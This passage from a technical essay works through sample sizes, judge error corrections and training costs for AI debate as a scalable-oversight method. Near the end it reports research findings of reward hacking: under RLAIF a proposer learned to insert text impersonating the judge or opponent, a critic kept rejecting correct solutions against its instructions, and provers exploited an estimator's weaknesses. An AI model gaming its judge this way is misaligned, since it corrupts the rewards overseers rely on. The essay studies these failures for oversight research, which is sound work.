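With real model results, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test, by 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and by 3.05 on a second reading test. The number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard error, so the second reading test was only as precise as a test with about a ninth as many independent questions. Debate experiments that use several questions about the same story may have this problem too.

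Verdicts also cluster by judge, because a person who is careless or gullible in one debate may well be so in the next. If each person judges nine debates, and we assume a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts by the same person, 1,000 verdicts would be worth about 560 independent ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported results separately for people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19. An evaluation that does this needs enough judges in each group, because a total that is large enough for the combined result may be too small for either group.

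Judges who assess the same claim can give related verdicts even if they never speak to each other, because an unusually persuasive argument can mislead several of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* treated the verdicts that group members gave before any discussion as independent when combining them with other results, although members of each group were assessing the same claim. The paper avoided this problem when it tested the accuracy of the groups' decisions by counting each group once.

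### Intervals for small samples

The simple interval fails when there are few debates or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a judge accepts all 20 of a model's answers, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 debates are too few to show that the model is perfect. If the judge accepts 18 of the 20, the interval runs from 77% to 103%.

The library by Chandrahas offers two alternatives. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is:

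[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. The Clopper-Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. It is usually a little wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage. For 20 out of 20, it starts at 83%.

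Small paired comparisons also need an exact test. Suppose two protocols face the same 100 questions and differ on 15, with one winning ten and the other five, a five-point lead. Fifteen fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. The leader would have to win 12 of the 15, a nine-point lead, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Chandrahas uses when the two sides differ on fewer than 25 questions.

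### The size of published debate evaluations

Published studies vary widely in size, and the number of model calls is a poor guide to their precision. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million calls across nine tasks but sampled only 128 questions from each task. That is over 4,000 calls per question, spread over different judges, protocols and settings. At an accuracy near 80%, 128 questions give a margin of error of about seven percentage points per task. Combining the five text tasks in which debaters and judges had the same information reduces the margin to about three points.

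Those researchers usually debated each question twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and averaged the results before calculating an interval, which correctly counted two related debates as one observation. They also found that debating each question once, with the answers in random order, gave almost the same precision and would have halved the number of debates.

At the smaller end, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* used 100 questions and a single judge model in an experiment it called demonstrative. With 100 questions, a rate near 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The experiment found no significant effect from longer debates, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

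Studies with human judges are also fairly small. If the 953 judgements in Khan and colleagues' final test were spread evenly over four versions of debate and consultancy, each version would have about 240 judgements and a margin of error of at least five percentage points. Most of these studies could therefore detect large differences between protocols, but not differences of one or two points.

### From precision to number of debates

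A few hundred or a few thousand debates are enough for many evaluations. With the reasoning model judge priced earlier at 32 cents per debate, 683 debates cost about $220, and with Prolific judges at $4.77 per debate they cost about $3,260. But detecting a one-point difference on shared questions takes about 23,500 debates, which would cost about $7,500 with the model judge and $112,000 with the human judges.

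The table gives the total number of judged debates, counting both arms of a comparison. The totals hold for rates near 80%, unrelated questions, one debate per question in each arm, and, when both arms use the same questions, verdicts that differ on 15% of them. The first column is the margin of error on each side when estimating a single rate, or the difference a study would detect with 80% power when comparing two.

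| Margin or difference | One rate | Two rates, separate questions | Two rates, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 580 | 220 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,180 | 930 |
| 3 points | 683 | 5,880 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 13,000 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 51,200 | 23,500 |

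## How judge errors change the number needed

The numbers of debates calculated so far don't account for the mistakes judges make when grading a model. How much it helps to add debates depends on whether those mistakes are random or systematic.

Judge noise is random variation. A noisy judge may accept an answer on one reading of a transcript and reject it on the next. Judge bias is systematic error. For example, a judge who likes long arguments may accept long wrong answers every time. More votes or more debates average out noise but not bias, so collecting more verdicts from a biased judge only narrows the confidence interval around an incorrect estimate.

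Evaluators can turn some biases into noise. Model judges often prefer an answer because of its position. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that the share of test cases in which a judge kept its verdict after the two answers swapped places ranged from 40% for JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained as a judge, to 85% for OpenAI's o1-preview. If the evaluator randomises the order, position helps wrong answers no more often than right ones. Evaluators can't randomise the order in proposer-critic debate, because the critic always speaks after the proposer.

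### More votes or more debates

Suppose an evaluator runs n debates on separate questions and buys m votes on each transcript. The variance of the average verdict is:

(B + J/m) / n

B is the variance between debates, which comes from the questions and from how the debaters happened to argue. J is the variance between votes on the same transcript. If the debaters cost c per debate and each vote costs v, the whole evaluation costs n(c + mv). Multiplying the variance by the cost gives a figure that does not depend on n:

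(B + J/m)(c + mv) = Bc + Jv + Bvm + Jc/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the cheapest number of votes:

m = √(J × cost of debate / (B × cost of vote))

This formula doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator with more money should run more debates and keep the same number of votes on each. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar rule for repeated judge calls on a benchmark, in which the best number of items grows in proportion to the budget.

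*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) provides measured values for B and J. Two model judges scored answers to 29 questions over 50 trials, and 55.3% of the variance in scores lay between questions (B) and 44.7% within them (J). These were quality scores, not debate verdicts, so they serve only as an illustration. With reasoning debaters at 27 cents per debate, the formula gives 6.3 votes per debate for a cheap reasoning judge at 0.55 cents per vote, and two for a judge at the debaters' own price, 5.5 cents per vote. For a Prolific participant at $4.50 per vote, it gives 0.2, which means buying one vote per debate and spending the rest on new debates.

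The number of votes per debate matters little when votes are cheap. For the same precision, taking six votes per debate from the cheap judge costs 31% less than taking one, and taking three costs 27% less. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues used in training would cost about the same as six. But with the expensive judge, eight votes would cost 46% more than two.

An evaluator can measure J in a pilot by having the judge vote twice on each transcript. For yes-or-no verdicts, J is half the share of transcripts on which the two votes differ. B and J add up to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the judge accepts. The sample-size formulas in the previous section use p(1 − p), so they already include the variation from a single vote.

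Other measurements suggest that J is often smaller than in this example. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), sampling a new response from the model produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges on the same response. The benchmark combined three judges, which had already averaged out some of their noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test with no judge, and its method spent the budget on more questions first.

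### More judges

Extra votes from one judge don't reduce its bias, but votes from different judges may. *CyclicJudge* (2026) adds a judge-bias term to the variance. If an evaluator draws K judges at random from a panel of T, and σ² is the variance of the judges' individual biases, this term is:

(σ²/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

This term falls only as K rises, not as the number of questions grows, and it reaches zero when the whole panel takes part. The paper's method assigns each response to the next judge on the panel in turn. An evaluator could do the same with debates at no extra cost if all the judges charge the same price, since each transcript would still need only one vote.

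Rotation cancels the differences between judges but cannot remove a bias the whole panel shares, because the paper measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average. Judges built in similar ways probably share many errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* examined 174 automatic judges from a few closely related training recipes and found that one more judge of the same sort added little new information.

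*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that on three of its four benchmarks, two judges scoring 30 items gave more reliable results than a single judge scoring any number of items. The limit on a single judge's reliability depended on the pool of judges considered. With a pool of nine judges, the limit was below the usual standard of reliability on those three benchmarks, but with six newer judges it rose above that standard on three of the four.

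### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each type of mistake can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptances include correct answers and some wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

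Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 72 of the 90 correct ones and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so the observed rate is 74%. The correction gives (0.74 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6, which is 90%.

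The same shift would happen if the judge's errors were purely random. Random errors cancel out only if the judge wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts, and here it wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly accepts 2. Taking the majority of several votes on each transcript would reduce random errors, but it would not help with wrong answers the judge accepts every time.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives an observed rate that is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. In their simulations with 1,000 verdicts from this judge, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. A corrected interval that used 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time.

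Correcting the rate also magnifies its sampling error, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Compared with a perfect judge, the number of debates needed rises by a factor of:

p(1 − p) / [t(1 − t) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²]

Here p is the observed rate and t is the true rate. The table shows this factor for judges that are equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Its last column gives the number of debates needed to estimate a rate of 80% to within three percentage points. All the figures are for an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates exactly.

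| Judge's accuracy | True rate 50% | True rate 80% | True rate 90% | Debates for ±3 points at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 683 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 2,580 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 6,290 |
| 60% | 25 | 38.5 | 67.7 | 26,300 |

Current judges can fall in the lower half of this table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between pairs of chatbot answers and agreed with people's preferences 68.34% of the time. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so judges may well do better on questions with a definite answer.

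In the table, raising a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% cuts the number of debates needed at a true rate of 50% from 6.3 to 2.8 times the number needed with a perfect judge. If adding a second debater improved accuracy that much, debate would cost less than consultancy for the same precision, even at twice the price per transcript.

Judge errors also distort comparisons between two models. If the judge is 80% accurate on both models' answers, a true difference of five points appears as three. If the judge is more lenient towards one model, the results can show a difference that does not exist, and more debates would only make that false difference look more certain.

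### The limit set by calibration labels

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from calibration labels, which are answers that someone has already established to be right or wrong. With m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

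Here s is sensitivity and c is specificity. Running more debates reduces only the first term. For an 80% accurate judge, a true rate of 90%, and 100 labels of each type, the standard error is 6.5 points with 1,000 debates, 6.1 with 10,000, and 6.0 with unlimited debates. Even with unlimited debates, the 95% interval therefore extends about 12 points either side of the estimate.

Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about sensitivity, because most of the answers are correct. Using 180 correct and 20 wrong answers would reduce the standard error to 4.7 points. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about that mix, whereas finding 100 wrong answers would require checking about 1,000.

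An evaluator who has checked a random sample of answers could instead count how many are correct. With 200 labels, this direct estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, less than half that of the corrected verdicts. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is just under one point. In this example the debates add nothing, because the labels alone give a more precise estimate.

Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to reverse this result. Their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, with unlimited verdicts, must be at least 85% accurate when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

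*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question on problems with known answers. Eight models judged each other's answers, which gave 56 pairings of a judge and another model on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Each judge was a single model that read an answer without a debate, so a good debate might have improved the results.

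A judge with high accuracy can still increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time on this test, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

In the six successful pairings, the savings on labels also had to cover the cost of the judge. Choi and colleagues estimate that this happens when a human label costs more than nine cents in the best pairing and more than $21.55 in the worst. A specialist's label at $30 would exceed all six thresholds, but a quick label from an online participant would not exceed the highest.

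### Combining labels with verdicts

The sensitivity and specificity correction uses labels only to learn about the judge. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also uses them to estimate the rate itself. The evaluator takes a random sample of debates, establishes the right answer for each, and has the judge give verdicts on both this sample and a much larger set. The estimate is:

average label + λ × (average verdict on the larger set − average verdict on the labelled sample)

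Suppose a model is right in 88% of 200 labelled debates, and the judge accepts 72% of its answers in those debates but 74% in the larger set. The labelled debates were probably a little harder than average, so PPI raises the 88% estimate by the two-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. The original version of PPI sets λ to 1, which gives 90%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ according to how well the verdicts predict whether the model is right. For an 80% accurate judge and a true rate near 90%, λ is about 0.28, and the estimate is 88.6%.

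The table compares these methods for a true rate of 90%, 200 randomly chosen labels and an unlimited number of debates. The figures are calculated from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Standard error, 80% judge | Standard error, 95% judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.7 points | 1.7 points |
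| PPI | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

PPI++ makes 200 labels about as informative as 240 with the 80% judge and 510 with the 95% judge. The gain with the 80% judge may not justify thousands of debates.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and they used 10% of them as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected interval never contained the true rate.

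PPI++ was clearly the best of the three corrections, but its intervals were no narrower than those from the labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a rate near 50%, the simple formula gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, and even in theory the best of them could have reduced the number of labels needed by only about a fifth. Choosing λ with so few labels also adds some error.

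*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, using automatic scores to organise the sample that people will label. Choi and colleagues tried a version of this. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then labelled answers from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Evaluators could group debates by the judge's confidence in the same way.

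According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of PPI used to evaluate AI also assume that the choice of debates doesn't depend on earlier results. An evaluator who keeps running debates between whichever models look closest needs a version that allows earlier results to guide the choice.

### How accurate are human and model judges?

*AI Safety via Debate* used human judges, and recent evidence about their accuracy comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as mirror-image molecules or supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The paper reports 507 human decisions, but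 each comparison uses far fewer of them.

| Condition | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
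| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The five conditions with individual judges include 493 people, slightly fewer than the stated total. The main result, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people. Of these, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, and the result remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028).

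The evidence that these judges were accurate is weaker. The 95% interval around their 57.6% accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than guessing. Final accuracy was nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24 points. Debate's advantage looks larger when measured by how much accuracy improved, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

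In the three conditions where people judged the claim they had just read about, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) gave the correct answer after the debate. If such judges were equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, estimating a rate near 50% would take about 33 times as many debates as with a perfect judge. Estimating it to within three percentage points would then take about 36,000 debates, or $170,000 at the earlier price of $4.77 each.

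Panels of three raised human accuracy but would not substantially reduce the number of votes needed. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time, very close to the 62.5% observed. A panel that is right 62.5% of the time needs 16 times as many debates as a perfect judge. Each debate takes three votes, so the panel needs 48 votes for every debate a perfect judge would need, compared with 33 for single judges. Weighting votes by confidence lowers the panel's total to 32, about the same as for single judges, but the advantage of weighted over majority voting came from only two of the 72 groups.

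Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, a gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 198. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The more than 75,000 model decisions in the paper all concern the same 100 pairs of statements.

Even so, some of the model judges would be much better than people for measuring a rate on these questions. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, at 90.4% accuracy, the measurement would need about 1.5 times as many debates as with a perfect judge. GPT-5.2 was accurate mainly because it could already answer most of the questions, so this result doesn't show how accurate it would be on questions it can't answer.

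Panels of models did not gain significantly from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. The study's design partly explains this. All the judges in the voting panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some to start from a false belief and others from a true one, and gave each belief the majority in half of the panels. The majority therefore tended to follow its instructions, which illustrates shared bias but doesn't show whether different models would correct each other by voting. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, accuracy fell from 61.3% before the debate to 58.3% after it, then rose to 64.3% after discussion.

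Some of the labels may also be wrong. The researchers wrote the true and false statements from reliable sources, but no experts in those fields checked them. Wrong labels would make the judges' measured error rates wrong, along with any correction based on those rates.

### When there are no true labels

The questions debate is meant for may have no labels. The confidence interval then describes how often the judge accepts answers, not how often they are correct. If a judge accepts 74% of answers in 10,000 debates, the evaluator knows the acceptance rate to within one percentage point. The share of correct answers could still be 74%, 90% or some other figure, depending on the judge's errors.

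Sometimes only some of the questions have labels. Choi and colleagues show how to bound the overall accuracy by assuming first that all the unlabelled answers are wrong, then that they are all right. For example, if a model is right on 90% of the questions that people can check, and these make up 70% of the total, its overall accuracy is between 63% and 93%. Extra debates about the checkable questions would not narrow that range.

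The most practical option is to measure the judge's error rates on similar tasks with known answers and apply them to the hard tasks. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the model is right more often on one set of tasks than on the other. PPI generally does not, because it assumes that the labelled debates represent all the others. However, Lee and colleagues' correction requires the judge to have the same error rates on both sets, which is hard to confirm without labels for the hard tasks.

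This assumption may not hold. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 74% when the other model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from only about 25 labels, so some of the difference is chance. Wrong answers to harder questions may also be more difficult to expose, and debaters trained to win may learn which mistakes the judge makes.

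Small changes in the judge's error rates can substantially change the estimated true rate. In the earlier example, an observed rate of 74% and a judge with 80% sensitivity and specificity gave a true rate of 90%. If the sensitivity on the hard tasks is 85%, the true rate is 83%, and if it is 75%, the true rate is 98%.

An evaluator could instead assume only that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values within those limits that best fit the data. For example, if the observed rate is 68% and sensitivity and specificity are each between 75% and 90%, the true rate is between 66% and 89%. This wide range reflects the uncertainty about the judge better than a narrow interval would, but the evaluator still has to justify the limits.

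The evaluator can also create labels by planting errors. They alter a correct proof or program, hold a debate about it, and see whether the judge notices the error. This measures specificity on material as difficult as the real task, but assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as the model's own. The evaluator also needs some answers known to be correct, both to alter and to measure sensitivity.

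Comparing two models requires less than measuring the accuracy of either. If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for both models, the model with the higher observed accuracy is also the more accurate one, even if nobody knows either model's true accuracy. This would be enough to choose between two versions of a model, but not to decide whether either is safe to release. The comparison is unreliable if the judge favours one model's style. Lee and colleagues found cases on Chatbot Arena in which uncorrected verdicts ranked the models in the wrong order.

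Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is right, debates should lead the judge to the truth even on questions that nobody can check independently, provided that the debaters are skilled enough to find the decisive argument and the judge can follow it. Researchers can test whether these two conditions hold only on questions with known answers, so applying the results to harder questions again assumes that the judge's accuracy carries over.

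## How many judged debates a training run uses

Debate training takes one judged debate per rollout, so three settings determine the size of a run:

judged debates = steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt

judge calls = judged debates × votes per debate

The total can vary widely, as two invented examples show. A small run of 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, uses 102,400 judged debates. A large run of 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, uses about 8.2 million. If the judge votes eight times on each debate, as in Kenton and colleagues' study, the small run needs 819,200 judge calls and the large one needs 65.5 million.

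*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives a formula for comparing the rollouts on a prompt, in a method called group relative policy optimisation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rollouts on a prompt get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, but the developer still pays for them.

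The number of steps depends on how much improvement the developer wants. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that models trained on mathematics problems improve along a curve that flattens out:

gain so far = largest possible gain / [1 + (M/C)^B]

C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, using three times M gives 75% of the gain and using nine times M gives 90%. A developer who accepts a somewhat weaker model can therefore skip most of the debates.

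### Counts from published runs

Published settings are easy to misread because researchers use terms such as "step" differently. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained a model to use a search tool, defines a step as one round of sampling and learning. Each step used 256 prompts with five attempts at each, so 500 steps produced 640,000 attempts. Each step also adjusted the model 80 times using the same 1,280 attempts. Counting each adjustment as a step would overestimate the total number of attempts by a factor of 80.

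In DeepSeek's report, a "rollout" is a batch of 8,192 outputs, which the company split into 16 parts, one for each training step. Each step therefore used 512 outputs, 16 for each of 32 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million outputs.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run on an eight-billion-parameter model took 7,400 steps. At their default of 48 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, that is about 5.7 million attempts. They also tested the model every 100 steps with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. Over the whole run, these tests would add about 1.2 million attempts, about a fifth as many as the training.

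Smaller projects use far fewer. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a search agent for 100 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 12,800 rollouts in total. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) used a model judge for 90 steps, with a batch size of 512 and eight responses per prompt. That run used 46,080 responses if the batch size counts responses, or 368,640 if it counts prompts.

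None of these runs used debate, so their counts show only how many debates a run of the same size would need. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an older experiment that did use debate, and its count is much smaller. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,252 questions about short stories, with two debates per question, one for each side the model could take.

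In each debate, the side in training wrote two versions of its first speech, then two versions of its second speech to follow each one, which produced four transcripts. The judge's confidence in these transcripts determined which speeches the model should prefer. The two rounds of training used 1,252 × 2 × 4 × 2, or about 20,000, judged transcripts. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training.

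Direct preference optimisation kept the number of judged debates low because it trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses. The second round reused the pairs from the first. In most current reinforcement learning, the model produces new attempts as it changes, and each needs its own reward.

| Run | Steps | Attempts per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glasseek* | 100 | 128 | 12,800 |
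| Arnesen, Rein and Michael's debates | Two rounds | About 10,000 per round | About 20,000 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 90 | 512 or 4,096 | 46,080 or 368,640 |
| Illustration, small run | 200 | 512 | 102,400 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 500 | 1,280 | 640,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million |
| Khatri and colleagues | 7,400 | 768 | 5.7 million |
| Illustration, large run | 1,000 | 8,192 | 8.2 million |

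The two runs with over five million attempts used automatic answer checks instead of a judge. DeepSeek's later training was much shorter and used reward models for general questions, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high rewards without doing the task well. If the batch size stayed at 512, at most about 205,000 outputs received these rewards.

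A run of 8.2 million debates would be unusually large compared with published runs that use judges. But developers stop early partly because the judge becomes unreliable, so if debate keeps the judge reliable for longer, longer and more expensive runs become worthwhile.

### Debate training compared with RLAIF

Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that debate can do this. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The weaker judge stayed fixed throughout training and solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

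The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers it rejects. Like macro-F1, the MCC is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 76 of those and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, it is right 80% of the time but its MCC is only 0.22.

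Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the rewards it gave kept rising. The proposer had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its responses did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not learn the same tricks.

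Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with RLAIF, a difference of about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the true answers. The estimate pools three RLAIF runs and four debate runs that used different prompts or word limits. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

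The stability matters more than the two points because, on tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer than one that the developer has to stop at the right moment.

The critic behaved less well than these results suggest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues consider this tolerable because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic can exaggerate or even lie as long as the proposer becomes more accurate.

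Other experiments had worse results. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose but the critic learned to defeat correct answers with spurious objections. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models in a version of debate where competing provers argue before a model that estimates whether their claims are true. On reading tasks with known answers, the provers exploited the estimator's weaknesses or ended up making uninformative arguments. A developer could pay for millions of debates and get a worse model than plain RLAIF would produce.

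### What debate adds to the cost of RLAIF

Much of the cost of debate training also arises in RLAIF, because both methods generate the proposer's answers, ask a judge to score them and then adjust the model. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes per rollout in both methods.

Ordinary RLAIF can take as many judge calls. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, had a judge compare every pair of rollouts on the same prompt. With 16 rollouts, for example, that takes 120 comparisons, or 7.5 per rollout. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared each response with one fixed answer from another model, which takes one comparison per rollout. NVIDIA also trained that judge to reason more briefly, to speed up training.

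Debate adds critiques and divides the training between two roles. For each prompt, Kenton and colleagues chose either the solution or the critique turn at random and trained the model only on its responses at that turn. When they chose the solution, the model wrote several solutions and one critique of each. When they chose the critique, it wrote one solution and several critiques of it.

With eight rollouts per prompt, both cases produce eight judged debates. The two cases average 4.5 solutions and eight critiques per prompt, while RLAIF requires eight solutions. At the earlier illustrative prices, a turn with hidden reasoning costs about nine cents and eight votes from a cheap reasoning judge cost four cents, so one prompt would cost $1.04 with RLAIF and about $1.45 with debate.

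That 40% difference understates the extra cost, because only half of the prompts train the proposer. RLAIF provides eight training solutions for $1.04, or 13 cents each. Debate provides an average of four for $1.45, or 36 cents each, which is 2.8 times as much.

Kenton and colleagues' lower learning rate for debate could add much more to the cost. If progress were proportional to the rate, a quarter of the rate would require four times as many steps, and the extra cost would rise from 2.8 to about 11 times. This estimate is probably too high, since models often don't learn in proportion to the rate, and practice at finding errors could also help the model solve problems. The researchers warn, however, that the two roles may interfere with each other when they share one model, and that separate models would need twice as much memory.

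The paper doesn't report enough to work out how many judged debates the training run used. It shows training progress only as a percentage of the full run, without the total number of steps or the number of prompts per step. Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, which could be after 100 steps or 4,000. Kenton and colleagues confirm only that debate took more steps than RLAIF and made the software more complicated.

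In preliminary tests, the researchers tried to save on training by keeping the critic fixed and training only the proposer, but the results were no better than RLAIF. The critic apparently has to keep learning to find the proposer's new tricks.

A cheaper judge looks more promising. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This made judging less reliable, but when they also gave the proposer a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the normal judge. A rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge. A developer could therefore save on the judge and pay for an extra turn, although only a third of the prompts would then train the proposer's solutions.

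Debate is meant to provide better rewards, which can also reduce the number of rollouts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a research agent using detailed scoring criteria for each question and matched an earlier system's average score in 140 steps instead of 1,900. It used 6.8 times fewer rollouts and cost about $1,700 instead of more than $30,000.

### Human verdicts for training

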